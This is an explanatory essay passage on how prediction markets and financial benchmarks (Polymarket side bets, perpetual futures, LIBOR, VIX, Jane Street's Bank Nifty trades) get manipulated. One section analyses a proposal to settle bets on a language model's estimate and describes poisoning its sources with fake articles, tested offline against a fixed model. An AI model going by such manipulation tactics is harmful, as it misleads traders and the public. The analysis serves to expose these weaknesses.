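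The Iowa and Manifold results conflict less than they seem to. The Iowa market had about a thousand active traders and a steady supply of opinion polls, whereas the average Manifold market in the experiment had 27 traders. The five-point pushes were also small enough to look plausible. Traders have a reason to buy when a price falls from 54 to 10 with no news, but few would notice anything odd about a rise from 30 to 35. This is a problem for contracts with a threshold, where a small push may be all a manipulator needs.

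Rasooly and Rozzi expect that a push of a given size might last longer in the very largest markets, because it would cost more to undo and traders might assume that anyone spending so much must know something. Nobody has tested this with random trades.

### Why a side bet weakens the defence

Hanson's argument is about average accuracy, but a side bet pays on the price at one particular moment. Suppose that manipulators make a market more accurate over the year but distort its price by three cents at noon on Friday. If a side bet settles at that time, its holder collects on the distorted price and keeps the money after the price recovers.

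Even a fast recovery may be too late if a side bet settles on the distorted price. In the TradeSports case, Rhode and Strumpf estimated that the trader would have lost a little over 10% of the roughly $20,000 he put in if he had bought his contracts back at once. Without a side bet, he would have lost more than $2,000 and gained only some newspaper coverage. If he had also held 10,000 contracts that each paid a dollar when the price at 2:33 was below 45, their payout would have covered that loss several times over. The traders who bought Bush contracts at 10 would also have made money, at the expense of whoever sold the trader his side bet. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* reports the same timing for bets on Bitcoin, where the price partly recovered just after the contracts settled.

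A slow recovery can make the push cheaper. The trader in the simplest model lost money because the price had already fallen back when she sold. If nobody else reacts, the price is still high when she starts selling, and her sales lower it along the same path by which her purchases raised it, so she loses only the fees. Other traders therefore have to act before the contract settles to protect the settlement price, and before she sells to make her lose money on the push.

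Whoever sold the manipulator her side bet has a strong reason to act in time, because they lose if she wins, and they can trade against her in the primary market. Attempts to manipulate a price this way can fail, as one did on Polymarket in 2024. But the sellers may be many small traders who each have little at stake, and any one of them who traded against her would bear the whole cost of protecting them all.

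Traders with no side bet may decide to join the push instead. Rhode and Strumpf mention a "Soros effect", in which investors believe that a single rich speculator made the trades and will keep trading to hold the price up. They thought this unlikely in Iowa, where nobody could invest more than $500. On a site without such limits, everyone can see from a listed side bet that somebody may want the price above 5 cents until Friday. A trader who buys Yes at 3 cents and sells to the manipulator at 4.5 makes 50% in a few days. Selling Yes at 3 cents earns only about 3% by the end of the year. At least for a while, buying is the better trade even for someone certain that the event won't happen.

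### When the manipulator knows something

So far the manipulator has had no information of her own. A reader commenting on Overcoming Bias raised a harder case, asking how an insider with real information could prove that she isn't a manipulator if traders learn to ignore manipulators.

Economists and computer scientists have studied this in markets where people take turns to change a published probability. Under the usual rule, someone who moves it from p to r earns

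b × log(r/p)

if the event happens, and b × log((1 − r)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't, where b sets the stakes. A trader who expects no other chance to profit does best to report what she believes. The rule stops working so neatly when she has something else to gain.

Stanko Dimitrov and Rahul Sami studied a trader with an interest in two markets. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Moller (2010) illustrate their argument with a small example in *Composition of Markets with Conflicting Incentives*. Four outcomes are equally likely. Alice's information rules out two of them, and Bob's rules out one of the two that remain. Bob trades first and raises the probability of the true outcome from 25% to 50%. Alice infers what he knows from his trade and raises it to 100%. With b at $100, each earns $69.

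Now suppose that Alice first has a chance to trade in another market, on a question that her information settles. If b is only $30 there, she earns $21 by moving the probability from 50% to 100%. But Bob sees her trade, works out what she knows, and moves the probability of the true outcome in the larger market straight from 25% to 100%, which leaves her nothing to earn there. She would rather leave the first market's price alone, give up the $21 and earn $69 later in the larger market.

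Dimitrov and Sami show that Alice generally stops telling the truth in the first market if the second market's stakes are larger by enough. She blurs her report so that Bob can't be sure what she knows. The second market still ends up with all the information, because Alice trades last and has no further reason to hide anything, but people who rely on the first market get a worse forecast. Neither market in this example settles on the other's price, so a second market can make the first less accurate even when no settlement rule connects them.

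Chen and colleagues consider a trader who gains directly from a high price. Their example is a vaccine maker that trades in a market on the coming flu season. Health officials will use the final price to decide how many doses to buy. The company trades first, other traders follow, and everyone knows that the company wants a high price.

Say the company's evidence puts the chance of a bad season at either 40% or 60%, and convincing the others that it is 60% would be worth $19 in extra sales. If the company believes f and reports r, it expects to lose

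b × [f log(f/r) + (1 − f) log((1 − f)/(1 − r))]

compared with an honest report. With b at $100, a company that believes 40% loses about $8 by reporting 60%. It would therefore lie, and the others have no reason to trust a report of 60%. But reporting 70% would cost it $19.20, which is more than the lie is worth. A company that really believes 60% can report 70% for about $2.30. When the other traders see 70%, they can conclude that the company has the stronger evidence, and they move the price to wherever all the evidence points. The company exaggerates, but nobody is deceived.

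This works only if a company with strong evidence is willing to exaggerate at least as far as one with weak evidence. A threshold can break that condition. When the company's evidence is strong, other people's evidence will often be strong too and will push the price over the threshold anyway. Being believed may then be worth more to the company when its evidence is weak, so it would pay more to lie than to prove it was telling the truth. Even when the condition holds, another outcome is possible, in which the company makes the same report whatever it knows and the others learn nothing from it. Chen and colleagues give reasons to expect the informative outcome, but they don't claim to know which would occur in practice.

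If the others aren't sure whether a trader has an outside stake, and the stake may be large, they can no longer reliably infer what the trader knows from the trades. Someone with a stake can copy whatever an honest trader would do, and no affordable exaggeration would distinguish the two. This could realistically happen on Polymarket, where accounts are pseudonymous and a person can hold a side bet in one account while trading in another.

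The manipulator's aim is also unknown in Hanson and Oprea's model, but the uncertainty does no harm there because other traders can discover the truth for themselves and profit from it. The vaccine maker in Chen and colleagues' model has evidence that nobody else can get. Other traders are therefore a much better defence in a market on an election with daily polls than in a market where only the person with the side bet knows the answer.

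## What happens when people bet on the price of a forecast?

In September 2024, Polymarket offered a bet on its own odds for the US presidential election. Struct's *Favorite to win on Polymarket this Friday* gives the rules. The contract compared Kamala Harris's and Donald Trump's prices in the main election market every minute from noon to 2:59 p.m. on September 6, and paid out on whichever candidate was ahead in more of those 180 comparisons. Ties didn't count. In the rules' example, Trump wins by leading for 60 minutes to Harris's 20, with the two tied for the other 100.

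### Three hours in September 2024

On Thursday, Trump was seven points ahead (The Block, *Trump extends lead over Harris on Polymarket to seven percentage points*, 2024), so side contracts on Harris were cheap, starting Friday at about 3 cents. Sethi reconstructed the trading in his newsletter and found that one trader spent over $11,000 on about 140,000 of them, at an average of 8 cents. If Harris had led for most of the window, the contracts would have paid $140,000, a gain of almost $130,000. To make that happen, a group of traders bought heavily on Harris and against Trump in the main market. One of them put in about $2.5 million.

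That sum is far larger than the $130,000 prize, but most of it was never at risk. Edelstein puts the prices at around 47 cents for Harris and 51 for Trump. At 48 cents a share, $2.5 million buys about 5.2 million shares. If prices later fell back, each cent of average overpayment would cost about $52,000, so an average of 2.5 cents would cancel the gain on the side contracts. Sethi thought that a successful push would still have left a six-figure profit. For that, the average overpayment could be no more than about half a cent. His estimate is optimistic unless the trader could buy most of the shares before the price moved much.

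The push failed. Trump stayed ahead for most of the window, and according to Sethi, the manipulators recovered nearly all their money and lost a few thousand dollars, less than the side contracts cost. But the price of those contracts passed 20 cents around the start of the window, so someone who had bought them at 8 cents could have sold half for about $14,000 and covered the cost of all of them. Buyers of the side contract could therefore profit from an attempt that looked likely to work, even if it failed.

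Other accounts give different sums. Protos' *Did a Polymarket trader rig election odds for a side bet?* mentions a pot of $4 million and a loss of over $52,000, out of $2.9 million in assets, on the largest trader's profile. *Manipulation-Resistant Prediction Market Derivatives with Language Models*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, describes an attacker spending about $7 million for a possible payout of $1.5 million. Some of these figures may cover several traders, and the loss on the profile may include unrelated bets.

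The size of the loss affects whether to expect further attempts. Suppose success would have brought in $100,000 after all costs. If failure costs $5,000, the plan is worth trying if it has more than about a 5% chance of working, but if failure costs $52,000, it needs more than about a 34% chance.

Harris's price was probably easier to push up than Trump's, because her contract was less liquid, as CoinDesk (2024) noted shortly before the election. But the side contract's rules made manipulation in her favor harder, because she had to lead for longer than he did.

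The statistician Andrew Gelman called this kind of manipulation "interfering with democracy." Sethi saw his point. If supporters think their candidate is losing, they give less money, volunteer less and may not vote, which makes the loss more likely.

### The odds of the Second Coming

Polymarket kept listing bets on odds. By February 2026, it had a web page showing the minute-by-minute prices used to settle them. The side bet on Christ's return, which had a 5-cent threshold, covered the hour after midnight on February 17. Struct counts $826,000 in trading by 1,175 traders, while Edelstein gives just over $665,000.

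The main contract reached its 4.7-cent peak on February 10. Gizmodo's *Checking in on Polymarket* reported that the side bet was trading at around 25 cents with about a week to go. Nobody expected theological news within the week, so this price was in effect a one-in-four chance that somebody would push the main contract's price over the line. One trader wrote under the contract that it was "100% manipulation", and another called it a bet on whether the manipulation would succeed. The manipulation did not succeed, and the side bet settled at zero.

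Polymarket nevertheless promoted the rise on X as an increase in the odds. On February 8, a CoinDesk story republished by Cryptonewz (2026) reported that traders had doubled the implied odds of the Second Coming, from 1.8% in early January to about 4%, and that the contract had outperformed bitcoin. Few readers will have believed that the Second Coming had become more likely, but the same headline about a Senate race would have looked like news about a candidate's chances.

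The price also stayed up after the side bet expired. It was still 4 cents on February 19, and Polyguana's *Will Jesus Christ return before 2027?* shows 4% in mid-March. We can't attribute all of this to the February push. Polyguana labeled the contract "Parent For Derivative", so other side bets may have been supporting the price. Capozzalo and Squiffs (2026) also report in *Polymarket Traders Vote on Jesus' Return* that a user had accidentally contributed $70,000 to a new scheme that rewards people for trading in a chosen market, and that trading in this market surged.

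The price fell back slowly, which helped the people who had pushed it up. Someone who bought steadily as the price rose from 2.5 cents to 4.7 paid about 3.6 cents on average, and could have sold at a profit a week later if her own sales didn't lower the price too much.

Edelstein counted at least nine Polymarket bets on odds that February. One was on how high the odds of Trump acquiring Greenland would go by March 31, and another was on whether Democrats would overtake Republicans in the Senate market by the same date. The Senate contract paid out on Yes, after $152,000 of trading. Struct also lists settled contracts on the odds of a long government shutdown, an interest rate decision and the Honduran presidential election. All of these have expired, and it is unclear how many new ones Polymarket has opened since the spring.

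### Do these bets have a use?

Sethi thinks that bets on election odds "serve no legitimate purpose" and that Polymarket should stop offering them. He accepts that stock options and index futures also pay according to prices in other markets, so he needs a reason to treat bets on odds differently.

Options on shares are useful for hedging because shareholders lose money when the share price falls. A company that would lose money under a Harris presidency can hedge that risk in the main election market. It loses nothing if Harris is ahead on Polymarket for most of a Friday afternoon. People who own election contracts and may have to sell before the vote can lose money when the odds move. They could use an option that pays when the price drops, though they could also sell some of their contracts now. A yes-or-no bet on who leads during three particular hours would be a clumsy hedge for either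 group.

Even ordinary prediction markets provide little hedging so far. *Different Markets* (2026) attributes this to thin trading, which leads people who want protection to use conventional options and futures. It argues that prediction markets benefit society mainly through the information in their prices, and therefore recommends strict rules against manipulation and few or none against informed trading. If that is right, a side bet that distorts the main price makes it less informative, while providing a hedge that hardly anyone needs.

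A bet on odds could also provide useful information. Suppose an unbiased forecast now stands at 30%. The chance that it ever reaches 60% is at most a half, because the event must happen at least 60% of the time when the forecast gets there, and a higher chance would put the current forecast above 30%. A contract without a deadline would therefore add little to what the main price already implies. But a contract on whether the odds will pass 60% by Friday would show how much news traders expect this week, which could be useful to a campaign or a newsroom. It can only do this if nobody is likely to push the price past 60%. The 25-cent price of the side bet on Christ's return instead reflected traders' confidence that someone would manipulate the main price.

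Sethi's objection doesn't extend to election markets in general. When the CFTC cited his work on manipulation in its case for stopping Kalshi's election contracts, he replied that several competing, transparent markets would be a better defense against manipulation than a ban. In remarks that Gelman discusses in *Election prediction markets*, he also describes a limit on manipulation. Manipulators can gain by moving a market's prices when people trust those prices, but if manipulation becomes common, people ignore them and there is no longer a reason to move them.

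Side bets weaken this limit because they pay on the price whether or not anyone believes it. Almost nobody thought 4.7 cents reflected the real chance of the Second Coming, but people who had bet on the price reaching 5 cents could still make money by pushing it there.

### Perpetual futures on odds

In 2024, several cryptocurrency exchanges offered another kind of bet on Polymarket's odds, called a perpetual future. This is a contract that follows a reference price and has no fixed end date. When it trades above the reference price, traders betting on a rise make regular "funding" payments to those betting on a fall, and when it trades below, the payments go the other way. Traders put up only part of the value of their position, so with fivefold leverage $120 supports a position worth $600.

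The exchange dYdX offered a perpetual called TRUMPWIN with up to twentyfold leverage. The dYdX Foundation's *A primer on TRUMPWIN on dYdX* lists hedging and speculation among its uses, and notes that Polymarket offers no leverage. Another contract, on the exchange Helix, allowed threefold leverage. Blockworks' *Polymarket spurs a sharp rise in prediction market offerings* quotes an explanation of how a trader could buy Trump shares on Polymarket, offset them by betting against him on Helix, and hope to collect funding payments whoever wins. The Helix bet reduces only the risk that the trader took on to collect those payments.

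Leverage gives manipulators a new target, the price at which an exchange closes a trader's position. Someone who buys at 60 cents with twentyfold leverage puts up 3 cents per contract. She loses all of it if the reference price falls by 3 cents, and the exchange will normally close her position before then. A brief dip on Polymarket can therefore wipe out her stake even if the price recovers within minutes. A trader who has bet against her gains from causing a dip, and the forced sales push the perpetual's price down further. DL News quoted a warning that TRUMPWIN relied heavily on Polymarket's data, whereas a token like Bitcoin trades on many exchanges. Blockworks' *D8X debuts leveraged Polymarket markets amid a flurry of launches* reports that the software company D8X set lower leverage limits when the odds were close.

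These contracts have a second weakness that has nothing to do with manipulation. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution-Aware Perpetual Futures on Binary Prediction Markets*, gives the example of a trader who buys 1,000 units at 60 cents with fivefold leverage, putting up $120. The price rises to 90 cents and her account grows to $420. Then the event fails to happen, the price drops to zero, and she loses $900, so she owes $480. In general, someone who buys x units at price p with leverage L and holds them to a losing end owes

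xp(1 − 1/L)

beyond what she put up, however high the price went in between. Unless she adds money or the exchange closes her position in time, somebody else has to cover the debt. With Bitcoin, the exchange can usually sell on the way down. Event contracts often jump. In Nechepurenko's data from one week on Polymarket in April 2026, the median price change in the final hour was 50 cents, among markets that still had usable prices by then.

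Nechepurenko replayed that week's prices with various safeguards. Raising the required deposit and lowering the leverage limit as the end approached forced more traders out of positions that would later have recovered. The full set of safeguards reduced the hypothetical losses to an exchange's insurance fund by only 5.1%. Halting trading near the end cut forced closures in the last hour by about 80%, because nobody could trade. But at fivefold leverage, the share of positions that ended in debt rose slightly, from 54.8% to 56%. Nechepurenko assumed that the perpetual has no effect on Polymarket's own prices, so the replay can't be used to estimate how much manipulation such a contract would attract.

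Funding payments also work badly when an event's odds are near zero. If an event trades at 1 cent on Polymarket and 2 cents on the perpetual, the perpetual is twice as expensive as it should be, but a payment based on the 1-cent gap is too small to give traders much reason to correct it. Nechepurenko shows that a payment proportional to the relative error would grow without limit as the odds approached zero, until the people who owed it couldn't pay. The price of a long shot like Christ's return is therefore an especially poor basis for a perpetual.

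Perpetuals have since become a big business for prediction market companies, though mostly on things other than forecast prices. Kalshi's drew more than $5.5 billion in trading in their first two weeks, and all 11 followed crypto tokens (Bloomberg, *Kalshi Aims to Expand Perpetual Futures After $5.5 Billion Debut*, 2026). When Polymarket opened its own to the public in September 2026, it listed 67, on stocks, cryptocurrencies, indices and commodities (The Defiant, *Polymarket Launches Perps With 20x Leverage*).

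### Markets that settle on their own last forecast

In all of these cases, settling bets on a forecast gave people a reason to manipulate the main market. But some questions have no other practical way to be settled. Nobody will ever know for certain how many crimes a policing reform prevented, and a market on the state of the economy in 2100 would take decades to settle. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market that pays people according to a later participant's forecast and still, under certain conditions, gives them a reason to be honest.

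Participants arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give their own. After each forecast, the market closes with some small probability. Suppose a participant moved the forecast from p to q, and the final participant left it at z. She receives

b × [z log(q/p) + (1 − z) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))]

which is the usual scoring rule for these markets with the final forecast in place of the true answer. If b is $100 and she raises the forecast from 50% to 70%, she earns about $17 if the final forecast is 80% and loses about $17 if it is 40%. The same market can also run on shares, in which case a Yes share pays 80 cents when the final forecast is 80%.

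She does best to report what she expects the final forecast to be. The last participant will have seen her report and many others. If everyone is honest, she has no reason to think the others' information will push the forecast up rather than down, so her best guess about the final forecast is her own belief.

But she could try to influence the final participant. The rule pays more when she and the final participant are both confident, so she might exaggerate and hope that the others believe her. Hiding her report from the final participant would instead tempt her to shift her forecast towards what everyone thought at the start. Srinivasan and colleagues solve this by making sure that at least k other people report after her, each with independent information, so that her report has little influence on the final one. The last k participants can't meet this condition, so they get a flat fee.

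How large does k need to be? The gap between her own belief and what she expects the final forecast to be is at most

¼ × [(1 − η)/η − η/(1 − η)] × (1 − δ)^k

where η is the smallest probability of any clue that a participant might receive, and δ measures how informative the clues are at a minimum. Suppose each person has a clue that points to the right answer 80% of the time. Then η and δ are both 0.2, and 21 later participants are enough to keep the gap below one percentage point. If the clues are right only 60% of the time, the formula requires 149. Removing the temptation to lie altogether may take more people still, especially if some clues are so similar that she could easily pass one off as another.

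The design also gives people little reason to agree on a number and repeat it. Anyone who leaves the forecast unchanged earns log(1), or zero, so everyone in the group would do better in an honest market.

But honesty also requires that participants start from the same beliefs, reason perfectly from the evidence, and know this about one another. They must be indifferent to risk. Brown and McCormick (2026), in *Carroll Mechanisms*, worry about several of these assumptions, and add that participants must not care what the final forecast is. They imagine two groups who disagree about how the world works. If the last participant comes from one group, members of the other are paid according to a view they reject, so they would do better to predict what the last participant's group will think than to report their own beliefs.

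The assumption that each account belongs to a different person would worry anyone who remembers September 2024. The final participant decides what everyone else earns. Random closing makes it hard to become the final participant on purpose, and the flat fee means she gains nothing from abusing the position. But if a site lets one person open many accounts, that person could make an early forecast and then submit the next k reports herself. Those reports would add no new information, and she would in effect be grading her own forecast. Brown and McCormick note that the market needs to count the last k people but can count only trades unless identities are verified.

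There is also no good evidence yet from real people. The review *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes an ordinary market on whether scientific findings would replicate. The organizers paid out on the final prices because the replications were taking too long, and the market proved right 75% of the time. But the traders had thought they were betting on the real results. The review calls a market that settles on its own final price "a bubble without a fundamental value." Srinivasan and colleagues' rules address part of that criticism, since an honest participant expects to do well if the others are honest. But the rules can't correct the market if the others aren't, and Srinivasan and colleagues name real-world tests as the most important next step.

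### Settling on a language model's estimate

*Manipulation-Resistant Prediction Market Derivatives with Language Models* was a response to the attempt to move Harris's odds. It proposes perpetual futures that follow a moving average of a language model's probability estimates instead of a Polymarket price. The model would base its estimates on many public sources. A trader could then spend $7 million on Harris shares without directly changing the number used to settle their side bet.

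The proposal has a simple argument for why this number would be hard to move. Suppose the estimate is a weighted average of what each source implies,

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

where the weights add up to 1. Someone who takes control of source i can change pᵢ by at most 1, from certain No to certain Yes, so she can change P by at most wᵢ. With 20 equally weighted sources, she can move the estimate by at most five percentage points. If the source she corrupts already implied 30%, she can raise the estimate by only 3.5.

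A shift of even a few points may be enough to change the payout of a contract with a threshold. The bound assumes that the sources are independent. If ten of the 20 are websites that copy the same news agency, one false story can move the estimate by up to 50 points. News sites also report on prediction markets. In February 2026, some reported that the odds of the Second Coming had doubled. Those stories should not affect a good model's estimate, but similar stories about a Senate race might. A trader could then still move the estimate by pushing the price on Polymarket.

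The proposal still relies partly on prices. A model that uses only public sources would miss traders' private information, so the design lets the model's estimate follow the perpetual's own price after a sudden jump, on the theory that the jump reflects such information. Unless the model can distinguish an informed buyer from a manipulator, this recreates the problem the design was meant to solve. The market makers in Kumar and Seppi's model faced the same difficulty, which the manipulator exploited for profit.

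A commenter on the forum objected that the scheme amounts to "trust these sources", so the contract could use the sources directly and leave out the model. This objection is strong when the bet is on whether something has happened, because an official result or a news report is enough to settle it. It is weaker when the bet is on a forecast, because few news articles state a probability and something has to derive one from them. But bettors then have to trust both the sources and the model's interpretation of them.

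The proposal also suggests fixing the model in advance so that anyone can rerun it and check the result. This would protect bettors against a dishonest operator. But it would also let a manipulator test a thousand versions of a fake article on her own computer and publish only the one that moves the estimate the most.

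## What do the financial benchmark cases show?

Contracts were settled on estimates long before anyone proposed using a language model's estimates for this. For decades, the London Inter-Bank Offered Rate, or LIBOR, determined what people owed on loans and derivatives worth hundreds of trillions of dollars. It was an average of banks' estimates of their own borrowing costs, so a bank could distort it by submitting a false one. Other benchmarks are calculated from real trades, so anyone who wants to move them has to buy or sell something. That costs more than submitting a false estimate, which costs almost nothing unless somebody finds out, but trades are easier to explain as ordinary business.

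### How banks' answers set LIBOR

LIBOR came from a daily survey in which each bank on a panel named the rate at which it could borrow from other banks, in a particular currency and for a particular period. LIBOR's administrators threw out the highest and lowest quarters of the answers and averaged the rest, so with 16 banks they averaged the middle eight.

This trimming stops a bank from dragging the average up with an absurd answer, but the bank keeps some influence. Suppose the answers run from 2.00% to 2.15% in steps of 0.01. The middle eight average 2.075%. Now the bank that would have said 2.00% says 2.20%. The calculation still discards its answer, but from the top of the list instead of the bottom. As a result, 2.04% drops out of the middle eight, 2.12% enters, and LIBOR rises to 2.085%.

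Many LIBOR contracts were swaps, in which one side pays a fixed interest rate and the other pays LIBOR. A bank due to receive three months of LIBOR on $100 billion gains $2.5 million if LIBOR rises by 0.01 percentage points. If three banks at the bottom of the list move to the top together, LIBOR rises by 0.03 points and the gain is $7.5 million. If a bank in the middle of the list answers 2.08% instead of 2.07%, the average rises by only an eighth of 0.01 points, which is still worth about $310,000. Trimming doesn't exclude that answer because it is close to the other banks' answers.

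Some derivatives traders asked the colleagues who submitted their bank's rate to go high or low, depending on which way they wanted the benchmark to move that day. Some also sought help from other banks. During the financial crisis, banks had a further reason to submit low rates, since a high one suggested that others were nervous about lending to them. A bank didn't have to borrow any money at the rate it submitted, so price impact did not restrain it.

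The main cost of manipulating the benchmarks was punishment. Authorities in several countries fined banks a total of roughly $9 billion. Barclays paid about $450 million in 2012, UBS paid $1.5 billion later that year, and Deutsche Bank paid $2.5 billion in 2015. Shareholders bore most of the fines. A trader who got the rate he wanted could expect a better bonus, though some traders faced prison.

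### When is an opinion false?

Tom Hayes, a former UBS trader, received a 14-year sentence in 2015 for conspiracy to defraud, later reduced to 11 years on appeal. Carlo Palombo, formerly of Barclays, received a four-year sentence in 2019 over EURIBOR, a similar benchmark for the euro. In July 2025, the UK Supreme Court unanimously quashed both convictions.

The UK Supreme Court's summary of *R (Respondent) v Hayes (Appellant); R (Respondent) v Palombo (Appellant)* (2025) explains that a LIBOR submitter had to weigh several sources to judge the rate at which his bank could borrow, because he could not read it off a screen. Because he also had to state the rate to at least two decimal places, he was usually choosing from a range of defensible answers. His submission was therefore an opinion, which would be false only if he did not hold it.

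Hayes admitted that he had tried to get submitters to choose numbers within the range that would help his trading, but he denied asking for rates they didn't believe. The judge at his trial told the jury that, as a matter of law, a submitter's answer could not be genuine if he had given any thought to commercial advantage. Given Hayes's admission, this left him with almost no defense. The Supreme Court held that the jury should have decided what the submitters believed. Jurors could have treated the trading motive as evidence that a rate was false, but the law did not require them to.

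The court also said that there was ample evidence on which a properly directed jury could have convicted Hayes. The Serious Fraud Office decided against a retrial, so no jury will now consider that evidence, according to LexisNexis' *UK Supreme Court quashes Hayes and Palombo LIBOR/Euribor convictions for jury misdirection* (2025). A US appeals court had already taken a different view from the English courts. In January 2022 it reversed the convictions of two other LIBOR traders, which prompted the review of Hayes's and Palombo's cases, according to the UK Supreme Court's case history (2025).

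The ruling exposes a problem with any benchmark that depends on judgment. Suppose each bank could honestly submit any rate within a range 0.04 points wide. If every bank picks the top of its range instead of the middle, LIBOR rises by 0.02 points, which is worth $5 million on the swap above. No bank has given a false answer, but the other side of the swap has still lost that money.

### The VIX auction

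The VIX, often called Wall Street's fear gauge, comes from real prices. Cboe, the exchange that runs it, calculates it from options on the S&P 500. An option gives its holder the right to buy (a call) or sell (a put) at a fixed "strike" price, and people pay more for options when they expect large moves. The calculation uses options that are out of the money, meaning that they would be worthless if they expired now. If the S&P 500 stands at 2,400, a put with a strike of 1,200 pays only if the index halves. Leaving out a small correction and the effect of interest, the formula is

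σ² = (2/T) × the sum of Q × ΔK/K²

where K is an option's strike, Q is its price, ΔK is the gap between neighboring strikes and T is the time to expiry in years. The VIX is 100 times σ.

Dividing by K² gives the most weight, per dollar of price, to the puts with the lowest strikes, which are among the cheapest and least traded options. The calculation also stops when it reaches two neighboring strikes with no bids, so a small bid at one of them can bring a run of further options into the index.

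VIX futures settle in cash once a month, on a value that Cboe computes from an opening auction in S&P 500 options. Suppose the S&P 500 is at 2,400, the options have a month to run and the VIX would settle at 12. A trader with 10,000 VIX futures raises the price of ten puts, with strikes from 1,000 to 1,450 in steps of 50, from 5 cents to 25 cents. This raises the settlement value to about 12.7. Each future pays $1,000 per point, so she gains about $6.8 million. Each put contract covers 100 units, so if she had to buy 2,000 contracts of each put to do this, the extra 20 cents would cost her $400,000.

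Griffin and Shams (2018), in *Manipulation in the VIX?*, found that trading in S&P 500 options jumped at settlement, but only in the out-of-the-money options that enter the VIX calculation. The jump was larger in options with more influence on the VIX, including those that can change which options count. Bloomberg View's *VIX manipulation!?* (2017) reports that in months when this trading pushed the VIX up, the options' prices jumped during the auction, peaked at around 8:15 a.m., the deadline for VIX-related orders, and fell back seconds after the auction ended.

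Cboe had an innocent explanation for why trading in the options that make up the VIX surged during the settlement auction. A trader whose VIX futures are about to expire may want to keep his bet on volatility, and he can do so by buying those options. If he buys them in the auction, he pays the same prices that determine what he receives for his futures. This argument applies Kyle's defense of large traders to the VIX market.

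To test the hedging explanation, Griffin and Shams compared trading in calls and puts, since a trader replacing his VIX futures needs both. They also looked at how many contracts were open around the settlement, and at a similar European volatility contract that settles by an entirely different procedure. Traders have as much reason to replace the European contract when it expires, but a manipulator's opportunities depend on the settlement procedure. They concluded that the results were inconsistent with hedging and consistent with manipulation.

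CAIA's *The CBOE and VIX* (2018) recounts how Cboe's chairman and president answered the accusations in an open letter in April 2018. The exchange earns money from VIX products, so it was not neutral, but some of its points are sound. BloombergQuint's *Is the VIX Being Gamed?* covers a December 20 settlement far below the previous day's VIX. Cboe replied that the everyday VIX uses the midpoint between buyers' and sellers' quotes, whereas the settlement value uses actual trades, and many of that day's trades were at the buyers' prices. If buyers bid 10 cents for an option and sellers ask 30, the everyday index uses 20 cents. One sale at 10 cents halves that option's contribution to the settlement value, even if no quote has changed.

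That explains how the two values can differ, but someone who wanted a low settlement would also sell at the buyers' prices. The spikes and reversals show that orders could move the auction a long way, but not who placed the orders or what else those traders held. Account records would help, because a trader who replaces all her futures with options at the settlement price has nothing to gain from moving it.

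### Jane Street and the Bank Nifty

In July 2025, India's securities regulator, SEBI, accused the American trading firm Jane Street of manipulating share indexes to profit from options. Most of the alleged manipulation involved the Bank Nifty, an index of 12 bank shares. The National Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025) reproduces the regulator's interim order, which analyzes January 17, 2024, in the most detail. Some Bank Nifty options expired that day, and disappointing results from HDFC Bank had just pushed the index down.

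On that day, people traded about 103 trillion rupees' worth of Bank Nifty options and 292 billion rupees' worth of the shares in the index, a ratio of 353 to one. SEBI measures options by the value of shares that would gain or lose as much when the index moves. About 1.6 million people and firms traded the options, but only 4,675 traded all three of the largest shares in the index. Most options traders therefore relied on a price set in a far smaller market.

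SEBI divides Jane Street's day into two parts. In the first, from 9:15 to 11:47 a.m., the firm bought 43.7 billion rupees of bank shares and futures on them, and it accounted for between 15% and 25% of all trading in most of those shares. During that time, it also bought puts and sold calls, which added 321 billion rupees to its bet on a fall. The index rose by about 600 points in the first eight minutes. At 9:20, a put with a strike of 47,000 cost 111 rupees.

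In the afternoon, Jane Street sold more than it had bought in the morning. The index closed at about 46,064, so the 47,000 put paid 936 rupees. By SEBI's figures, the firm lost 616 million rupees buying and selling shares and futures and made 7.35 billion on Bank Nifty options.

If SEBI is right, Jane Street profited from moving the index in both directions. Its morning purchases made puts cheap and calls expensive when it wanted to buy puts and sell calls, and its afternoon sales then lowered the index before the options expired. SEBI alleges the same pattern on 14 other days, though on some of them the trades may have run in the opposite order.

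SEBI alleges that Jane Street used a simpler scheme, which it calls "extended marking the close", on six more days. Bank Nifty options settle on a volume-weighted average of share prices over the last half hour of trading. On July 10, 2024, Jane Street sold 28 billion rupees of bank shares and futures between 2:30 and 3:30 p.m., while its options position, which would gain if the index fell, grew to 442 billion rupees. On three of the six days, all in May 2025, the alleged scheme involved the broader Nifty index. The exchange had sent the firm a warning letter that February.

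SEBI put the unlawful gains at 48.4 billion rupees over the 21 days, which Fortune (2025) converted to $570 million. This total counts all of the firm's profit on the relevant options but not its losses on shares and futures, because Indian law does not let a violator deduct such costs. It also does not subtract what the firm might have earned anyway. On January 17, for example, bank shares were falling for a good reason, and someone who bought puts that morning without trading any shares would also have made money.

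### Arbitrage or manipulation?

Jane Street denies manipulation and told its staff after the order that the trades were basic index arbitrage. Suppose the shares in an index cost 46,600 rupees, but buyers have pushed option prices up so far that a trader can use options to sell the index at 46,700. She can lock in a profit of 100 rupees by buying the shares and selling the index through options. An arbitrageur would therefore buy shares while betting on a fall through options. Her purchases would also raise share prices as a side effect of closing the gap.

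But an arbitrageur needs about as many shares as she has sold through options. On January 17, the position Jane Street added through options was 7.3 times its share and futures purchases, so the purchases could have covered only about a seventh of it. The timing also weakens this defense. To lock in the gap, an arbitrageur would hold the shares until the options settled and sell them in the last half hour, at close to the settlement price. Jane Street began selling before noon, and its options bet on a fall kept growing until 1:53 p.m.

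These facts are hard to reconcile with a simple arbitrage, but they don't rule out every other legitimate strategy. A firm might sell options that it considers overpriced, offset part of the risk with shares and accept the rest. In August 2024, Jane Street told SEBI that the share trades were meant to "manage overall delta". Delta is the amount a position gains or loses as the index moves. SEBI dismissed this as a bland statement. The explanation would be stronger if the firm could show which risk each purchase was reducing.

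SEBI also relies on a measure of price impact that is weaker evidence than it seems. For each of Jane Street's trades, SEBI takes the difference between the trade's price and the last traded price, then adds up the differences. By this measure, the firm's purchases of ICICI Bank shares on the morning of January 17 pushed the price up by 1,653 rupees, and everyone else's trades pushed it down by 1,659. The share traded below 1,010 rupees all morning and ended the morning about 6 rupees lower.

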